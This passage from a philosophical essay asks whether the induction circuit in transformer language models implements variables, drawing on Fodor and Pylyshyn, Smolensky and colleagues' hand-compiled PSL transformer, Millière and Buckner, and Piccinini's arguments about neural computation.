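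A model can use a retrieved token as its next cue if it writes the token into the text, but the next lookup can then be ambiguous. For example, the text "x dax . p x . p" is meant to give x the value "dax" and p the value "x". The circuit correctly continues the final "p" with "x", and the model then looks up "x". But storing "x" as the value of p has also given "x" a second successor, the full stop, so the circuit gives "dax" and the full stop equal weight.

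### Is matching just association?

A critic could accept all this and still say that the circuit merely associates neighbouring tokens. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that association doesn't respond to the structure of representations, and partial matches between "cat" and "dog" look like this kind of association.

The complaint is less convincing for exact matches. The circuit can connect two tokens after they have appeared together once in the current text, whereas an ordinary association needs training on that pair. This speed isn't decisive, because Kohonen's correlation matrix memory can also store a pair in one step. A stronger reason to call the circuit more than association is that it responds to whether two tokens are the same, not to what either usually goes with. It also responds to a form, since it treats "a b … a" and "c d … c" alike, although they have no tokens in common.

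Those who hold that the induction circuit supplies a variable can also point out that looking up a name involves only testing for equality. Association lists and production systems both rely on such tests, and nobody denies that they use variables. If matching by content disqualified the induction circuit, it would disqualify them too.

This defence answers the critic, but it doesn't show that the circuit has variables. An association list and the basic induction circuit both test for equality, but only the list has conventions for which pair takes priority and for telling names from values by their place in each pair. These conventions allow the list to return "c" after a reassignment and "dax" after following a reference.

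### One relation between neighbours

Another objection is that the previous_token subspace has a single fixed purpose, whereas a programmer can create a variable for anything. The subspace can record which token came before, but not who performed an action or which number belongs to a name.

The circuit has enough slots, since every position has its own and a longer text has more. On the name reading, any token can become a name by appearing in the text. Millière and Buckner add that attention heads work on small subspaces that need not overlap, so a model can have other subspaces for other relations. But each subspace needs heads that have learned to write and read it, while a program can introduce a new variable without retraining.

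The basic circuit can fail on even a simple assignment. Suppose the text is "x = 5 y = 7 x =", with each symbol a separate token. The circuit matches only the last token, "=", which both 5 and 7 have followed, so each gets half the weight and the circuit doesn't single out the value of x. A head that matched the last two tokens, "x =", would find 5. Olsson et al. and Todd et al. found that some trained heads do match more than one token.

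This remedy depends on a fixed format. If "x = 5" appears first and "the value of x is" appears later, the last few tokens no longer match. The model then needs a way to link both phrases to x and identify 5 as its value. It may have other mechanisms for this, such as labels shared by a name and its attribute, but then those mechanisms bind the value to the name, while the induction circuit searches and copies.

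### A symbolic language compiled into attention

These limits belong to one circuit, not to attention in general. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a transformer built by hand. The researchers write a production system as a symbolic program in a language called PSL. A compiler translates the program into instructions for an abstract machine based on queries, keys and values, and these instructions determine the transformer's weight matrices. Because the researchers chose every weight, they know what each neuron and connection contributes.

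In the test task, the network has to infer a template from an example and fill it with new material. The example might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated ( a compiler , the program )", so the template is that "x was V by y" becomes "V ( y , x )". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network must then produce "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )".

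Copying whatever followed an earlier token wouldn't solve this task. The value of x is several words long and moves from the beginning of the input to the end of the output. It also changes from "the program" in the example to "my big dog" in the test, so the network has to use the new value instead of the old one. Attention can support this rebinding if its queries and keys represent roles in the template as well as individual words.

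Smolensky and colleagues want the network to manipulate symbols without relying on what they mean. In one example, "twice x" becomes "x x". A language model could continue "twice a" with "a a" from the English meaning of "twice". If "thrice" replaces "twice" throughout, the correct continuation is still "a a", although this contradicts the meaning of "thrice". It should also be "a a" if the replacement is a meaningless string such as "GBq3". The task therefore requires the network to pass a version of the renaming test, and the most demanding examples consist entirely of random symbols.

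They also prove that PSL is Turing-universal, so it can express any computation a Turing machine can perform, given enough memory. This makes it hard to argue that matching queries with keys is inherently too weak for variables. But the result concerns a modified transformer with only attention layers and discrete attention, instead of the graded softmax weights that blended "b" and "c" in the rebinding example.

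The construction doesn't show that training would find such a program. Smolensky and colleagues explicitly leave open how training produces the ability to follow examples in a prompt and how existing language models do it. They hope their design will suggest hypotheses precise enough to test, and they say that finding the same mechanisms in trained models would vindicate symbolic theory. They also note that current networks still can't recombine familiar parts as robustly as people can, which would be surprising if those networks routinely ran programs like the constructed one.

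### Does the circuit only implement a classical mechanism?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks either fail to explain the systematicity of thought or explain it by implementing a classical architecture, in which case the classical theory is the real explanation. Someone who accepts the name reading might put the induction circuit in the second group and call it an association list made of vectors.

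Whether the induction circuit implements a particular algorithm is partly an empirical matter. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey gives a standard for this, based on work by Geiger and others. A circuit implements an algorithm if its states correspond to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Millière and Buckner add that the fit is usually approximate in practice.

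By this standard, the circuit implements an association list as long as each name has one value and no two names are similar. Replacing the value "b" with "d" then changes the answer to "d", just as overwriting a value would. When a text gives "a" a second value, the list returns the new value but the circuit returns a mixture of the two, so the correspondence fails. A better description of the algorithm would be "find the earlier matches and average what came after them". That algorithm is not variable lookup, although a classical computer could run it too.

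In his talk abstract, Millière rejects the dilemma. He argues that networks can learn to behave systematically by composing vectors, so classical models are not the only route to systematicity. The 2026 survey is more cautious and describes it as debated whether transformers with such mechanisms implement a classical architecture.

### Piccinini on neural hardware

Piccinini thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's second option is unavailable for brains. The classical theory he attacks holds that people think in a language-like system of digital symbols. He defines a digit as a state of one of finitely many types that a system can reliably tell apart, and digits form ordered strings. A stronger version of the theory would also require a memory separate from the processor, or programs stored in that memory.

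His case against it rests on evidence about neurons:

- Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, which are all-or-nothing events. But what matters about spikes is their rate and timing, and both vary by degrees. Neurons also don't synchronise their spikes precisely enough to form strings of digits.
- The same groups of neurons process information, store it and learn from it. No known neural memory consists of separate cells with addresses from which a processor can fetch arbitrary contents.
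- Gallistel has suggested that molecules inside neurons, such as RNA, could serve as symbolic memory. Piccinini accepts that RNA has a digital structure and may store some information. He sees no evidence that neurons compute with it digitally, and any result would still have to be converted into spikes to affect thought or behaviour.

He also rejects arguments that infer a classical architecture from what people and animals can do. He replies that even if Gallistel and King are right that changes in synaptic strength can't explain animal memory, some other nonclassical mechanism might. Behaviour alone can't show which architecture produced it, because many different architectures can produce the same behaviour.

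Two readers of Piccinini's paper objected that graded, noisy neurons could still implement a digital system at a higher level. He answers that turning physical states into a digital code takes precise placement, timing and control, and that there is no evidence of these in the brain. Smolensky and colleagues' network illustrates both sides of this dispute. It runs symbolic rules on numerical units, as the readers suggest is possible, but only because its designers set every weight and made its attention discrete.

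Piccinini's evidence about brains applies only partly to transformers. A language model receives tokens from a finite vocabulary in a definite order, so its input is digital by his definition. It keeps a separate record at each position while it processes a text. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, so it separates learning from processing more clearly than a brain does. Piccinini still classes large language models as nonclassical, because they encode information on continuous scales and process it with operations such as matrix multiplication and attention weighting.

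This verdict rules out a classical variable in Piccinini's strict sense, but not a nonclassical one. In his view, nondigital systems can bind properties to objects and process language-like representations. The induction circuit could therefore hold variables without digital symbols, provided it handled conflicting values properly. A digital register assigned "b" and then "c" contains only "c", whereas the circuit's output can contain half of each.
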